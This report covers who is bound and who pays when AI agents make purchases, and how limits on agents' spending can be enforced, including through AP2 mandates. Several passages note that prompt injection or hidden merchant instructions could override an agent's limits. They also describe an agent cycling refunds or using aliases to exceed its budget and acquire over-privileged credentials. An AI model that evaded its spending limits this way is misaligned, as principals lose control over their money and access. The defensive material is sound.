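In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal applied the law of mistake to trades that no person had reviewed. B2C2 used its own software to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault on the exchange cut off market data, and B2C2's software fell back on a price its programmer had set in advance. It sold Ether for about 10 bitcoin per unit, some 250 times the market rate. The buyers were customers whose positions the exchange's software was closing automatically. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

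Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 had known about it. Since no person had known of the trades as they happened, the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority considered what the programmer knew or believed from the time he wrote the program until the contracts were formed. He had not set the fallback price to exploit a mistake he expected other traders to make. Quoine had therefore breached its contract by reversing the trades. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have allowed the reversal because any reasonable trader who learned of the prices would at once have recognised a serious error.

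In the mug case, the comparable person is whoever programmed the shop's checkout. That programmer probably never thought about AI agents misreading a quantity, so the majority's approach would tend to bind the user to her order of 100 mugs. Mance's approach would give her a better chance of undoing the purchase if the order were obviously absurd, such as 100,000 mugs to a one-room flat.

But the decision concerned programs that follow fixed rules. B2C2's programmer chose the fallback price, whereas nobody at an AI company decides that a particular request for one mug should become an order for 100. The case also comes from one country and involved professional trading. While drafting the Model Law, UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to establish a party's state of mind from the design of its system and the circumstances in which the system was used, but left the matter to judges.

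In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the software belonged to the business rather than the customer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of its site, did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada suggested to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

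The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and Moffatt had relied on it. It did not hold that the chatbot had formed a contract for the reduced fare, although the decision is often cited as authority that companies are bound by what their AI systems promise. The tribunal hears small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. A shop could cite the case against a user who blames her agent, but unlike Air Canada, she is not a company giving the public information about its own prices.

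### Whether an AI agent can have authority

Air Canada's argument failed, but the law has developed rules for separate persons who act for others. Agency law binds a principal to acts within an agent's actual authority, which comes from what the principal has told the agent it may do or led it to believe it may do. It also binds the principal to acts within the agent's apparent authority, which comes from what the principal has led the other party to believe the agent may do.

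If the user had sent a human assistant to the shop for one mug, the assistant would have had actual authority to buy only one. An order for 100 would bind the user only if she had given the shop reason to believe the assistant could place it, or if she later approved it, for instance by keeping and using all the mugs. Applying these rules to AI agents would give legal weight to the user's instructions. Treating the agent purely as a tool, however, makes it hard to explain how it could exceed its authority.

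*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) says agency law has another advantage, since its clear rules on liability and authority reduce uncertainty in markets. The paper proposes a verifiable record of what a user has authorised, so that sellers would rely less on how much authority an agent appears to have. If the shop could see in the record that the limit was one mug, it could hardly claim to have believed that the agent had authority to buy 100.

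The main objection to applying agency law is that an AI agent cannot enter into an agency relationship. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a language model has no legal personality and cannot consent to act for anyone. It also does not owe the loyalty and care that the law demands of a human agent. A shop that sells to a human assistant who exceeds his authority may be able to recover its loss from him, but it cannot sue software, which also has no money to pay.

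*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* accepts that AI agents do not meet the legal conditions for agency, but argues that the arrangement resembles agency in practice because someone configured the system, gave it credentials and presented it to others as able to act. The paper proposes moving the human agent's duties to a person who can owe them, such as the company that deploys the system. This solves part of the problem, but a user with a shopping assistant would still need to know what her provider owes her when their interests conflict.

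Under agency law, whether the user is bound to buy the mugs depends largely on apparent authority. The shop saw an order from her own account, with her saved card and delivery address. If a court held that she had led the shop to trust orders from that account, agency law would bind her much as the Model Law does. But apparent authority normally requires the other side to believe it is dealing with someone's agent, and the shop may have thought she was placing the order herself. The doctrine therefore fits best when an agent identifies itself as one. UNCITRAL describes automated systems as tools without a will of their own, but does not intend Article 7 to displace agency law, so a country could apply both.

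### Protection for consumers in Europe

The European Law Institute, a non-profit that proposes legal reforms, would let consumers get out of contracts in more cases. In April 2025, its fellows adopted model rules on AI systems that shop for consumers, which the institute calls "digital assistants" (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). The rules cover both the contract under which a consumer obtains an assistant and the contracts the assistant helps the consumer make with businesses.

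Under the model rules, the assistant's actions count by default as the consumer's own. Article 22 limits this when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations, according to the institute's account of its *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025). If a user asks for one mug and the assistant orders 100, that seems a clear example, so she would probably owe nothing for the mistaken order. But under Article 8 of the Model Law, the order would bind her unless the shop knew, or ought to have known, that she had not expected it.

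The institute's rules also aim to prevent such orders. Article 6 requires suppliers to include a step where the consumer confirms or can object to a transaction, or else to let consumers opt out. With such a step, the user might have seen "100 mugs, $1,200" before the order reached the shop.

At the institute's webinar, the law professor Sophia Tang questioned whether its approach differs from agency law, since it calls assistants tools but gives them features of agents. She also worried about fairness to traders when assistants behave unpredictably. The mug shop may have packed and posted 100 mugs before it hears of the mistake, and Article 22 could leave it with the cost even though it did nothing wrong. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission praised the rules for adding legal certainty but warned that some might go too far and discourage innovation.

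A consumer cannot yet rely on Article 22 in court, because the institute's rules are only a proposal. Existing European Union law gives much less guidance. In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, Busch (2026) says one of the most urgent gaps is the lack of clear rules on whether agents' contracts are valid and enforceable. He also finds little specific guidance on who should pay when an agent buys the wrong product or exceeds a spending limit. Busch helped write the institute's rules. He wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, in a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

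The Consumer Rights Directive might happen to help the user. It requires an online trader to make sure that a consumer "explicitly acknowledge[s]" an obligation to pay, usually by pressing a clearly worded button. Otherwise, the order does not bind the consumer. Busch considers it unclear whether an agent can give this acknowledgement or whether a person must. If only a person can, the shop could enforce neither the order for 100 mugs nor an order for one. An agent that sends its order directly to the shop's software may never encounter a button.

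Busch recommends settling these questions in the Digital Fairness Act, which he expected the European Commission to propose in the third quarter of 2026. Until European law changes, the user's legal position will depend largely on national contract law. In practice, her rights to return goods may matter more than whether the purchase is legally attributed to her, and they should be considered together with the cost of the purchase.

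### How a retailer's terms change the result

Retailers can address this in their own terms without waiting for legislation. Target, an American retail chain, reportedly changed its terms in March 2026 so that purchases by a customer's AI agent count as authorised by the customer. The table applies a simple term of that kind to the 100 mugs, assuming that the user accepted it herself when she opened her account.

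| Rules | The shop has no term about agents | The shop treats her agent's orders as authorised |
|---|---|---|
| Model Law without Article 8 | The order is hers, unless the law of mistake helps | The term may also serve as the agreed method of attribution |
| Model Law with Article 8 | She escapes if the shop should have noticed the mistake | The term may remove that escape |
| UETA | The order is probably hers, and the error rule does not help | Mistake becomes harder to argue, because she accepted more of the risk |
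| Agency law | She gave no actual authority for 100, so apparent authority decides | The shop can rely on her own agreement as evidence of authority |
| European Law Institute's model rules | The order is probably not hers | The shop may rely on the term, but she could challenge it as unfair |
| Current EU law | Unsettled | Unsettled, and she could challenge the term as unfair |

The term has this effect because the parties can override most of the rules by agreement. Article 7 of the Model Law gives priority to a procedure the parties have agreed on, and Article 8 applies "unless otherwise agreed by the parties". A court could still read the term narrowly, because accepting responsibility for an agent's purchases is arguably different from giving up the right to object when a shop can plainly see that a purchase is a mistake.

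A contract cannot remove a person's right under section 10 of UETA to correct a personal error. If a user mistypes a quantity in the shop's own assistant and has no chance to check it, she can cancel even if the shop's terms make her responsible for every error. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that courts may refuse to enforce terms that place all responsibility on users, on the ground that they are grossly unfair.

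If the user's agent opened the account and ticked the box, the retailer would need a basis outside the terms, such as UETA's section 9, for attributing that acceptance to her. Otherwise, it would be relying on a term the agent accepted to prove that the agent could accept terms. A principal can avoid this problem by having a person open accounts with important suppliers and read their terms on agents. The agent's provider may also have terms that limit what the user can recover if the agent was at fault.

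Businesses that trade regularly can negotiate a fairer division of risk. The draft terms by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner let them define an "unexpected outcome" in advance as an action outside the limits written into the contract, an action the parties could not reasonably have expected, or an action outside the limits the user set in the system. If the wholesaler's contract with its supplier used the first definition and capped automated orders at $5,000, a $200,000 order would count as unexpected.

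The draft then offers several consequences for an unexpected order. In one version, the order does not bind the buyer. In another, the buyer must promptly notify the seller that it rejects the order, or the order stands. That version protects a supplier who would otherwise load a lorry without knowing anything was wrong, but the wholesaler must have someone check its agent's orders every day. A further option removes the exception for a party that uses a system the contract does not permit, so the wholesaler could lose its protection if it replaced an approved agent with a newer one.

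## Working out what a purchase or booking costs over its whole life

An order that binds the principal can cost far more than the price at checkout, as with the design program and its 12-month minimum term. An exit fee or renewal date may also appear only in the terms, which an agent can accept without showing them to the principal.

### Exposure from one day to the next

A principal's exposure on a given day t is:

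$$\text{exposure}(t) = \text{paid}(t) + \text{cost of ending}(t) - \text{recoverable}(t)$$

A hypothetical contract for a transcription service costs $40 a month, with a 12-month minimum term and a full refund available for the first 14 days. After that, the exit fee is half the remaining payments. The contract renews for another 12 months on the same terms, but with no new refund period, unless the customer gives 30 days' notice before the term ends.

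| Moment | Paid so far | Cost of ending | Recoverable | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | $40 | $0 | $40 | $0 |
| Day 20 | $40 | $220 | $0 | $260 |
| After six payments | $240 | $120 | $0 | $360 |
| After twelve payments | $480 | $0 | $0 | $480 |
| After the first payment of the renewed term | $520 | $220 | $0 | $740 |

On day 20 there are eleven payments left, worth $440, so the exit fee is $220. Including the $40 already paid, the least the principal can lose once the refund period is over is $260. If nobody cancels, the principal pays $480 over the year.

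A rule that lets the agent spend up to $50 per purchase would allow this contract, because the agent pays only $40 when it signs. It would also allow ten such contracts. By day 20 the principal would have paid $400 and would have an exposure of $2,600.

Exposure includes money already spent, so it is the wrong figure for deciding whether to leave. On day 20, leaving costs another $220 and staying costs another $440. Staying therefore costs $220 more, and the principal should leave if eleven more months of transcription are worth less than that to it. For the design program at $100 a month, which had no early exit, exposure after three payments is $1,200. The vendor could agree to reduce only the $900 still owed.

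The amount a traveller could lose by cancelling often jumps shortly before the trip. Suppose the manager's agent books a $400 non-refundable flight and two nights in a Lisbon hotel at $180 a night, starting Wednesday. She can cancel the hotel for free until Monday evening, but after that the hotel charges for one night. If her host calls off the meeting on Monday morning, she loses $400, assuming she can't reuse the fare. If he calls it off on Tuesday, she also owes the hotel $180, which brings her loss to $580.

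### When each way out closes

Most statutory rights to cancel protect only consumers, so a company usually has to rely on its contract to cancel. The wholesaler and the online shop would therefore depend on the refund period and exit fee in their suppliers' terms.

A consumer in the European Union can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. For services, this period generally starts when the contract is made (De Smedt, 2026, *New EU Rules On Withdrawing From Online Contracts*), while for goods it starts on delivery. Since 19 June 2026, traders have also had to provide an online withdrawal function. The consumer fills in and confirms a short statement, and the trader must then send an acknowledgement with the date and time.

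An agent should be able to use this withdrawal function as easily as a person. Traders may not require a login to reach it, according to Mondaq's *New EU Withdrawal Button Requirement*. They must also provide it for sales through someone else's platform, such as a marketplace, according to Mondaq's *EU Withdrawal Buttons Required For Consumer Online Contracts From June 19, 2026*. The principal should have the agent save the acknowledgement, which proves that the withdrawal was in time.

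Withdrawing does not always bring a full refund. A consumer who cancels a service within the 14 days must pay in proportion to what they have already received, as Lewis Silkin's *EU Consumer Law Gets A Trim* (2026) explains. If the transcription service cost €480 a year and had no refund policy of its own, ten days of use would cost about €13. For digital content, such as a film or a font, consumers lose the right to withdraw if they ask for immediate access and acknowledge that this ends the right. An agent told to get a font "now" may tick the box that gives up this right while paying.

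The withdrawal right also doesn't apply to passenger transport, or to hotel rooms, car hire and leisure services booked for specific dates. A hotel that has kept a room free for Wednesday may not find another guest if the customer withdraws on Tuesday. So the right would cover a consumer's transcription contract but not the flight to Lisbon or the hotel.

American rules give air passengers much less time to cancel. An airline must either hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or let the passenger cancel within 24 hours for a full refund. The rule applies only to bookings made at least seven days before departure, and it does not bind online travel agencies. If a manager asks on Friday for a flight to next Thursday's meeting, the booking is not covered. An AI agent that books through an online travel agency to save $10 may lose this protection even for a trip months away.

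The US Department of Transportation's 2024 refund rules entitle passengers to their money back if the airline cancels or significantly changes a flight and they decline the alternative. The rules do not help passengers whose own plans change. The department said in 2025 that it would revisit parts of the rules, so a principal should check the current version before relying on them.

American rules on subscriptions deal mostly with how easy it is to stop paying. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the Federal Trade Commission's "click-to-cancel" rule. An older statute, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, still requires online sellers to disclose their terms, obtain informed consent and provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. The commission can still bring cases over such practices, and in September 2025 it secured a settlement with Amazon, which it had accused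 of making Prime memberships very hard to cancel (Busch, Fletcher and Ledger, 2026, *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age*). Some states have stricter rules. But a simple cancel button only stops the next renewal, and the customer may still owe the $220 exit fee.

The United Kingdom's new subscription rules start in January 2027. According to Cripps' *Is This The End Of Subscription Traps?* (2026), consumers will get a second 14-day cooling-off period when a trial ends or when a contract lasting more than 12 months renews automatically. Sellers will have to send reminders beforehand and offer online cancellation to anyone who signed up online. The government expects the changes to save consumers about £400 million a year, which suggests that people often forget subscriptions they took out themselves. They are even less likely to remember one an agent took out. If the agent signed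 up with its own email address, the reminder may go to a mailbox nobody reads.

Busch and colleagues explain that the European Union has no general rule yet on automatic renewals or on free trials that turn into paid contracts. Telecoms contracts are an exception. They can't tie a customer in for more than 24 months, and after an automatic renewal the customer can leave on a month's notice, paying only for that month. Several countries also have their own rules. Italy, for example, requires a reminder 30 days before a service contract renews, and Spain requires notice at least 15 days before a subscription renews. Until there is a common rule, the agent should record which country's law applies to each subscription.

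### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would put the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices into a single regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add rules on subscriptions and AI agents. National Law Review's *The Commission's Consumer Package* notes that the European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text. On 18 November the Parliament's website listed the proposal as being in the preparatory phase, according to Libnanews' *Entrapped subscriptions*. The rules would apply 12 months after entering into force, so consumers can't rely on them yet.

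Article 26 covers companies that offer consumers software able to conclude contracts for them. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the software would have to let consumers choose on first use whether to confirm every contract, only contracts selected by criteria such as a maximum price, or none. It would also have to show the key information about a contract before the consumer confirms it. A maximum price has the same weakness as the $50 spending rule, because the transcription contract would still go through without confirmation if the software compared the limit with the first payment.

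Whatever the consumer chose, the agent would have to disclose any conflict of interest its provider has, such as being paid for proposing a contract, and ask for confirmation. William Fry points out that a shop's own assistant might then never be able to buy from the shop's catalogue without asking. The proposal's recitals, which explain its purpose, also state that consumers keep their rights even when an agent acts with full autonomy, so a 14-day withdrawal right would still apply to a purchase that no person reviewed.

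The act would do less to settle who pays for an agent's mistakes. Article 2 leaves the validity and effect of contracts to national law, so the answer could differ across 27 countries. The proposal also does not expressly address merchants that hide instructions to agents on product pages. Its ban on manipulative design applies to interfaces that mislead consumers, and it is unclear whether misleading a consumer's software would count.

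For subscriptions, the proposal concentrates on trials and renewals. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *European Commission Proposes Major Reform Of Consumer Protection Law* (2026) explains that a trader would have to send a reminder before a free trial becomes a paid contract and obtain the consumer's express agreement. According to Libnanews, the paid contract would not bind the consumer unless the trader did both. This would make it much safer to let an agent sign up for trials.

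For contracts of at least six months, the trader would have to send a reminder between one month and 14 days before renewal. This would help a consumer with the transcription contract only if the reminder came before the 30-day deadline for giving notice. If it came 20 days before renewal, the consumer would have to rely on the act's separate termination rights. Traders would also have to provide an online termination button. As the Czech personal finance site Měšec.cz explains in *Předplatné půjde lépe zrušit. EU chce omezit pasti na internetu*, the button would make it easier to give notice but would not end every contract immediately. The law and the contract would still set notice periods and other conditions, so the button would not remove the exit fee on day 20.

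A companion proposal would change the withdrawal right for audio and video subscriptions. Consumers would have a month to cancel, and those who did would pay one month's fee. For longer contracts, that fee would be the monthly average over the whole term, including any discounted months (Lewis Silkin). If a streaming service cost €5 a month for three months and then €15 a month for nine, a consumer who cancelled in the first month would pay €12.50, even though the checkout page showed €5.

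### Who bears the loss in a payment dispute

A principal who can't get a refund from the seller may ask its bank or card company for a chargeback, which returns a disputed card payment to the customer and takes the money back from the seller. In the United States, the rights of the user whose agent ordered 100 mugs instead of one would depend on whether the agent paid the $1,200 by debit or credit card.

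Regulation E, which covers debit cards and other electronic payments from consumers' accounts, limits what consumers lose through unauthorised transfers. A transfer does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the card or login to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. According to a law-firm briefing on Mondaq, this exception also applies when an agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. If so, the user's bank would not have to refund the $1,200 or any later orders placed before she notified it. Switching off the agent in its own settings would probably not count as notice.

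One argument against this reading is that Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. But the bank could reply that the user furnished her login to the company that runs the assistant, or that she made the payment herself using a tool. The briefing on Mondaq describes the position between users and banks as largely settled, and a principal should plan on that basis.

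Credit cards leave more room for a dispute. Under Regulation Z, a payment is unauthorised only if whoever made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority. The user gave the agent her card, so she would probably lose on that ground. But the regulation also lets consumers dispute a charge for goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. She must do so in writing within 60 days of the card issuer sending the first statement that shows the charge. Her case is stronger if she refuses the parcel than if she unpacks it. The shop would answer that it delivered exactly what the agent ordered.

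If the card issuer's investigation finds in the buyer's favor, the issuer must credit her account, and in practice the shop bears the loss. The Mondaq briefing warns that buyers who merely regret a purchase can also use this process by claiming a delivery problem. A shop that gets too many chargebacks risks penalties or losing its card processing.

A chargeback is less useful for a subscription because it returns a payment without ending the contract. If the card company refunds the first $40 for the transcription service, the vendor can still claim the exit fee. The vendor may also argue that it provided the service as agreed, and the principal would then have to show that they never agreed.

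Company payments give the buyer less protection. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted with little variation, governs wire transfers and commercial payment orders. A bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a code for each payment. If the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. The customer can sometimes shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the order did not come from anyone it had entrusted with payments or through any access it controlled. The wholesaler could hardly prove that about its own agent, so it would have to recover its $200,000 from the supplier.

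Payments in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar, have no chargeback. Once a transfer is complete, the buyer gets the money back only if the recipient returns it. Some issuers can freeze tokens, but they do so mainly for crimes and court orders, not because a shop refuses a return. Paying this way removes one means of undoing the purchase as soon as it is made, so it suits small amounts and sellers the principal already trusts.

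American Express is currently the only card company that chooses to cover agents' mistakes on credit cards, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (November 2026). The claim appears in a list of advice from Aaron Painter, chief executive of the security company Nametag, and the article does not give the conditions of the coverage. A cardholder would need to ask American Express which agents and purchases qualify before treating the coverage as a chance to undo a purchase.

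If neither the seller nor the bank pays, the user can still make a claim against the company that provides the agent. No American statute clearly settles that dispute, so the result depends on what the user said, how the agent understood it and what records survive. The Mondaq briefing gives the example of a connecting flight that meets every stated preference but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The airline sold what the agent ordered, so the passenger would have to argue that the instruction included "a connection I can catch". PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a New York enforcement attorney told a banking conference that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, though one official's opinion does not change the law.

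Another Mondaq article calls such purchases "misauthorized", meaning that the principal delegated something to a genuine agent and the seller acted in good faith, but the principal did not want the result. The article also counts subscriptions that the principal never agreed to. The user, the seller, the payment company and the agent's provider may each hold only part of the record, so the outcome of a dispute may depend on who can prove what the user allowed. The principal should keep its own copy of the instruction and of the terms on the day of the purchase.

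### What a refund leaves behind

Suppose an agent buys a month of cloud computing for $20 and receives an access key. If the provider later refunds the $20 but nobody cancels the key, the agent or anyone who has copied the key may still be able to use it.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, treat this as a gap in how software controls purchases. Their model keeps separate records of the money, the delivery and the permission to use what arrived, so it can record that a purchase was refunded while the credential it bought stayed active. If only the money were counted, an agent with a $20 budget could buy a key, get a refund and repeat the purchase four times, ending with five active keys and its budget intact. In another of their examples, which involves no money, an agent uses four aliases to enrol four free worker agents, although its limit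 is one.

A purchase can also give the agent more access than the principal wanted. In a third example from Zhu and Wang, the agent is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated machine that can only read data. The amount, the order and the receipt are correct, but the credential that arrives has administrator rights and can affect outside networks. Zhu and Wang propose quarantining whatever the agent acquires until software has checked with the provider what access it gives. If that access is within the limits, the agent may use it through an intermediary but never receives the credential itself.

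In tests, this design accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang specified these test cases themselves, so the result shows that the software follows its rules, not how often real agents acquire too much access. The design also requires every use of the credential to pass through the intermediary, so it cannot help if a provider emails the key to the agent.

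More ordinary purchases leave things behind too. After the vendor refunds the design program, the principal may still have an account there that holds its logo files and card details. If the principal replaces the card, the vendor may receive the new details, because Visa and Mastercard run services that send them to merchants that stored the old ones. The agent may also have let the program read the company's shared drive, and withdrawing that permission stops only future access.

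During the clean-up, the principal should first save the invoices and any files it needs, then cancel keys and permissions, remove the card and finally close the account. If it closes the account first, it may lose access to the page that lists the keys.

### What to record at purchase

The agent should write down the terms before it pays, while it can still back out without penalty. The table shows such a record for the transcription contract, assuming the agent signs on 1 April 2027 and pays by consumer credit card in the United States.

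| What to record | Transcription contract |
|---|---|
| Total commitment | $480 over 12 months |
| End date | 31 March 2028, then renewal for another 12 months |
| Notice period | 30 days, so notice must arrive by 1 March 2028 |
| Exit cost | $220 from 16 April 2027, falling by $20 with each monthly payment |
| Refund window | Closes on 15 April 2027, at the hour and in the time zone the terms give |
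| Card dispute window | Closes 60 days after the issuer sends the first statement showing the charge |
| Proof | The user's instruction, a copy of the terms and the order confirmation |
| What will outlast a refund | Account, stored card, shared-drive permission and any keys |
| Who receives reminders | A named person, at an address that person reads |

The closing dates should go in that person's calendar, with a few days to spare, because the agent may no longer be running by then. If the agent can't find the exit cost or the notice period, it should leave the purchase to someone who can read the terms or ask the seller.

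## Giving an agent limited authority to spend

A spending limit is more dependable when software outside the agent checks it before any money moves. If the principal only tells the agent the limit, the language model may misread the instruction, or a prompt injection may override it. The simplest external limit is a prepaid card. A principal that knows the transcription contract will cost $480 could load that amount onto a card, which caps what sellers can collect but doesn't control what the agent buys or which contracts it accepts. Signed mandates can include more detailed limits.

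### What the user, the merchant and the agent sign

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 as a common set of rules for payments by AI agents. In April 2026 it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards. It also released version 0.2, which added support for purchases made while the user is away, according to The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*.

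Early descriptions of AP2, such as IBM's *AI gets a wallet*, include an "intent mandate" for the user's request and a "cart mandate" for the exact item and price, followed by the payment. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, instead has a checkout mandate for what the agent may buy and a payment mandate for how it may pay. Each can be open, which sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or closed, which authorises a single, final purchase. The open and closed checkout mandates roughly correspond to the earlier intent and cart mandates.

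Suppose the user who wants one $12 mug is at her phone while her agent shops. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed checkout that lists the items and the price. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", such as a screen in a wallet app. This surface must run on ordinary code without a language model. It shows her the purchase, confirms her identity (for example, by fingerprint), and creates the signed mandates. If the agent had put 100 mugs in the basket, she would see 100 mugs and $1,200 before approving the purchase.

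The agent sends the payment mandate to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which checks it and issues a token for this payment. The shop receives the token and the checkout mandate, compares the mandate with the checkout it signed, and has its payment processor take the money. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

Both mandates contain a hash of the shop's checkout. A hash is a short string calculated from a text, and it changes if the text changes. If someone altered the basket after the user approved it, the hashes would no longer match and the purchase would fail.

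AP2 also allows the company that provides the agent to sign the mandates with its own key after the user approves them, as long as the shop and the wallet trust that company. In a dispute, this signature would show that the company recorded her approval, so its value as evidence would depend on how well the company runs its approval screen.

### Purchases while the user is away

The agent does not sign anything while the user is present. If she wants it to buy the mug later without her, she approves open mandates in advance. These contain her limits and the agent's public key, which lets others check that a signature came from that agent. Once the agent has a signed checkout from the shop, it creates the closed mandates and signs them with the matching private key. It then presents the open and closed mandates together.

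In the mug case, the limits might allow one mug with a particular product code, from one named shop, for up to $15. The shop's software checks the items, and the credential provider checks the amount and the payee. An order for 100 mugs should fail both checks. The shop has a reason to skip its check, because enforcing the quantity means refusing a sale. But even if it did, the credential provider should refuse to pay $1,200, and the signed records would show the mismatch.

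AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also lets a merchant return an error and have the user approve the final checkout when a request is too vague to identify a product, such as an instruction to buy "a nice mug."

AP2 recommends giving an open mandate the shortest lifetime that allows the agent to finish. The sample mandate in the documentation expires after an hour. That would be long enough to buy the mug, but an instruction to buy shoes when their price falls below $100 might need to last for weeks. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* therefore recommends that agent software notify users of purchases and let them manage their active mandates, but leaves the design to developers.

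An agent could also try to use one approval for several purchases. AP2 forbids this unless a merchant or payment company has rejected the earlier attempt or the user has allowed repeat purchases. But the specification treats the agent as a possible attacker, so a rule that depends on the agent's compliance is weak protection. *Implementation Considerations* suggests that ordinary code check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. The credential provider should also keep a record of which mandates it has already accepted.

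### Card credentials and wallet limits

Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, the agent gives the merchant a payment credential with built-in limits instead of the user's card number. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the issuer checks the merchant, the amount and the expiry before money moves. These limits hold even if the agent misbehaves. They don't specify the goods, though, so a credential for up to $1,200 at the mug shop could pay for one expensive vase or 100 mugs. The protocol reduces this risk by tying the credential to a particular checkout session, but the user still has to check what is in the basket.

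Visa and Mastercard replace the card number with a token when an agent pays. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has agents sign their requests so that shops can tell approved agents from other automated visitors. A shop that recognises an agent still doesn't know what the agent's user allowed. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is meant to help with that. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) describes Verifiable Intent as a shared record of the actions a user has approved.

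Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the FIDO Alliance group developing common rules for agent payments. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 standardises how users define consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises how that consent is used as evidence. Evidence helps in a dispute, but it stops a payment only if the bank or network checks it first. A cardholder should therefore ask the card issuer which limits it enforces itself.

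Stablecoins have no card issuer to make these checks. The token contract, the program that records who owns the coins, accepts or rejects a transfer based only on what the wallet signed. If a mandate names an order but the wallet's signature doesn't, enforcing that limit depends on the merchant and the other companies involved. You et al. call this difference the "authority gap".

A wallet can grant a program an allowance, which lets the program withdraw coins up to a set total. An ordinary allowance doesn't restrict who receives the coins, and it has no expiry date. An unlimited allowance also has no cap, so the program could take everything in the wallet, including coins that arrive months later. Payments through x402, Coinbase's protocol for paying for web services, usually rely on a signature that authorizes only one exact payment to one recipient within a set time.

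| Method | Amount | Payee | Order | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 closed mandates | Exact | Fixed | Fixed | Optional |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Maximum | Fixed | One checkout session | Fixed |
| Wallet allowance for a set sum | Maximum total | Open | Open | None |
| Unlimited wallet allowance | Open | Open | Open | None |
| Usual x402 payment | Exact | Fixed | Open | Fixed |

A principal may end up using several of these at once. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warns merchants not to wait for one protocol to win, because probably none will. Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International are working to make their protocols interoperable (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*). For now, what an agent spends through one system may not count toward a limit set in another.

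### A mandate for the transcription contract

A principal that wants one year of the transcription service, at $40 a month, and nothing more might write this mandate:

> Until the end of 1 April 2027, the agent may take out one standard transcription plan from the named vendor. No single payment may exceed $40, and payments may not total more than $480. The principal's exposure may never exceed $480. The contract may not renew.

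The contract as offered renews automatically, which violates the last condition and would later exceed the exposure cap. The agent should therefore sign only if the vendor lets customers switch off renewal beforehand.

The table compares each condition with the limits in AP2, including those that AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines.

| Condition | AP2 setting | Enforceable under AP2? |
|---|---|---|
| One standard plan | Line items | Yes, if the plan has its own product code |
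| Only the named vendor | Allowed merchants and allowed payees | Yes |
| At most $40 per payment | Amount range | Yes, for payments the agent authorises |
| Sign up by 1 April 2027 | Expiry | Yes |
| At most $480 in total | Budget and agent recurrence | Partly, because it counts only payments under this mandate |
| Exposure never above $480 | None | No |
| No renewal | None | No |

These answers describe the specification, and shops may not yet carry out the checks. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) found no complete public deployment of AP2 to examine, so they built their own.

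The $480 limit doesn't count charges that a vendor makes to a stored card. AP2's recurrence setting doesn't control those charges either, because it covers only how often the agent may reuse a payment mandate. If the agent authorises only the first $40 and the vendor charges the card for the other 11 months, the total under the mandate stays at $40 while the principal pays $480.

The agent could instead authorise each month's payment under a separate mandate that lasts until March 2028. AP2 could then block a thirteenth payment, but blocking it wouldn't cancel a renewed contract. The vendor could still claim the unpaid $40 and the $220 exit fee.

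A restricted card credential could enforce the payee, the $40 maximum and its own expiry date. The usual x402 signature could do the same, and it allows only one payment, so the vendor would need a new signature to collect the second month. Neither method limits what the principal owes under the contract.

Developers can add their own limits to AP2 by defining a name, a data format and a rule for checking each one. A ban on renewals would be easy to define, since software could reject any checkout not marked non-renewing. But the ban would work only if the vendor stated its renewal terms in a form software can read and the companies checking the mandate supported the new limit. A cap on exposure would also need the exit fee for every stage of the contract. AP2's sample checkout gives the return policy only as the phrase "30-day returns".

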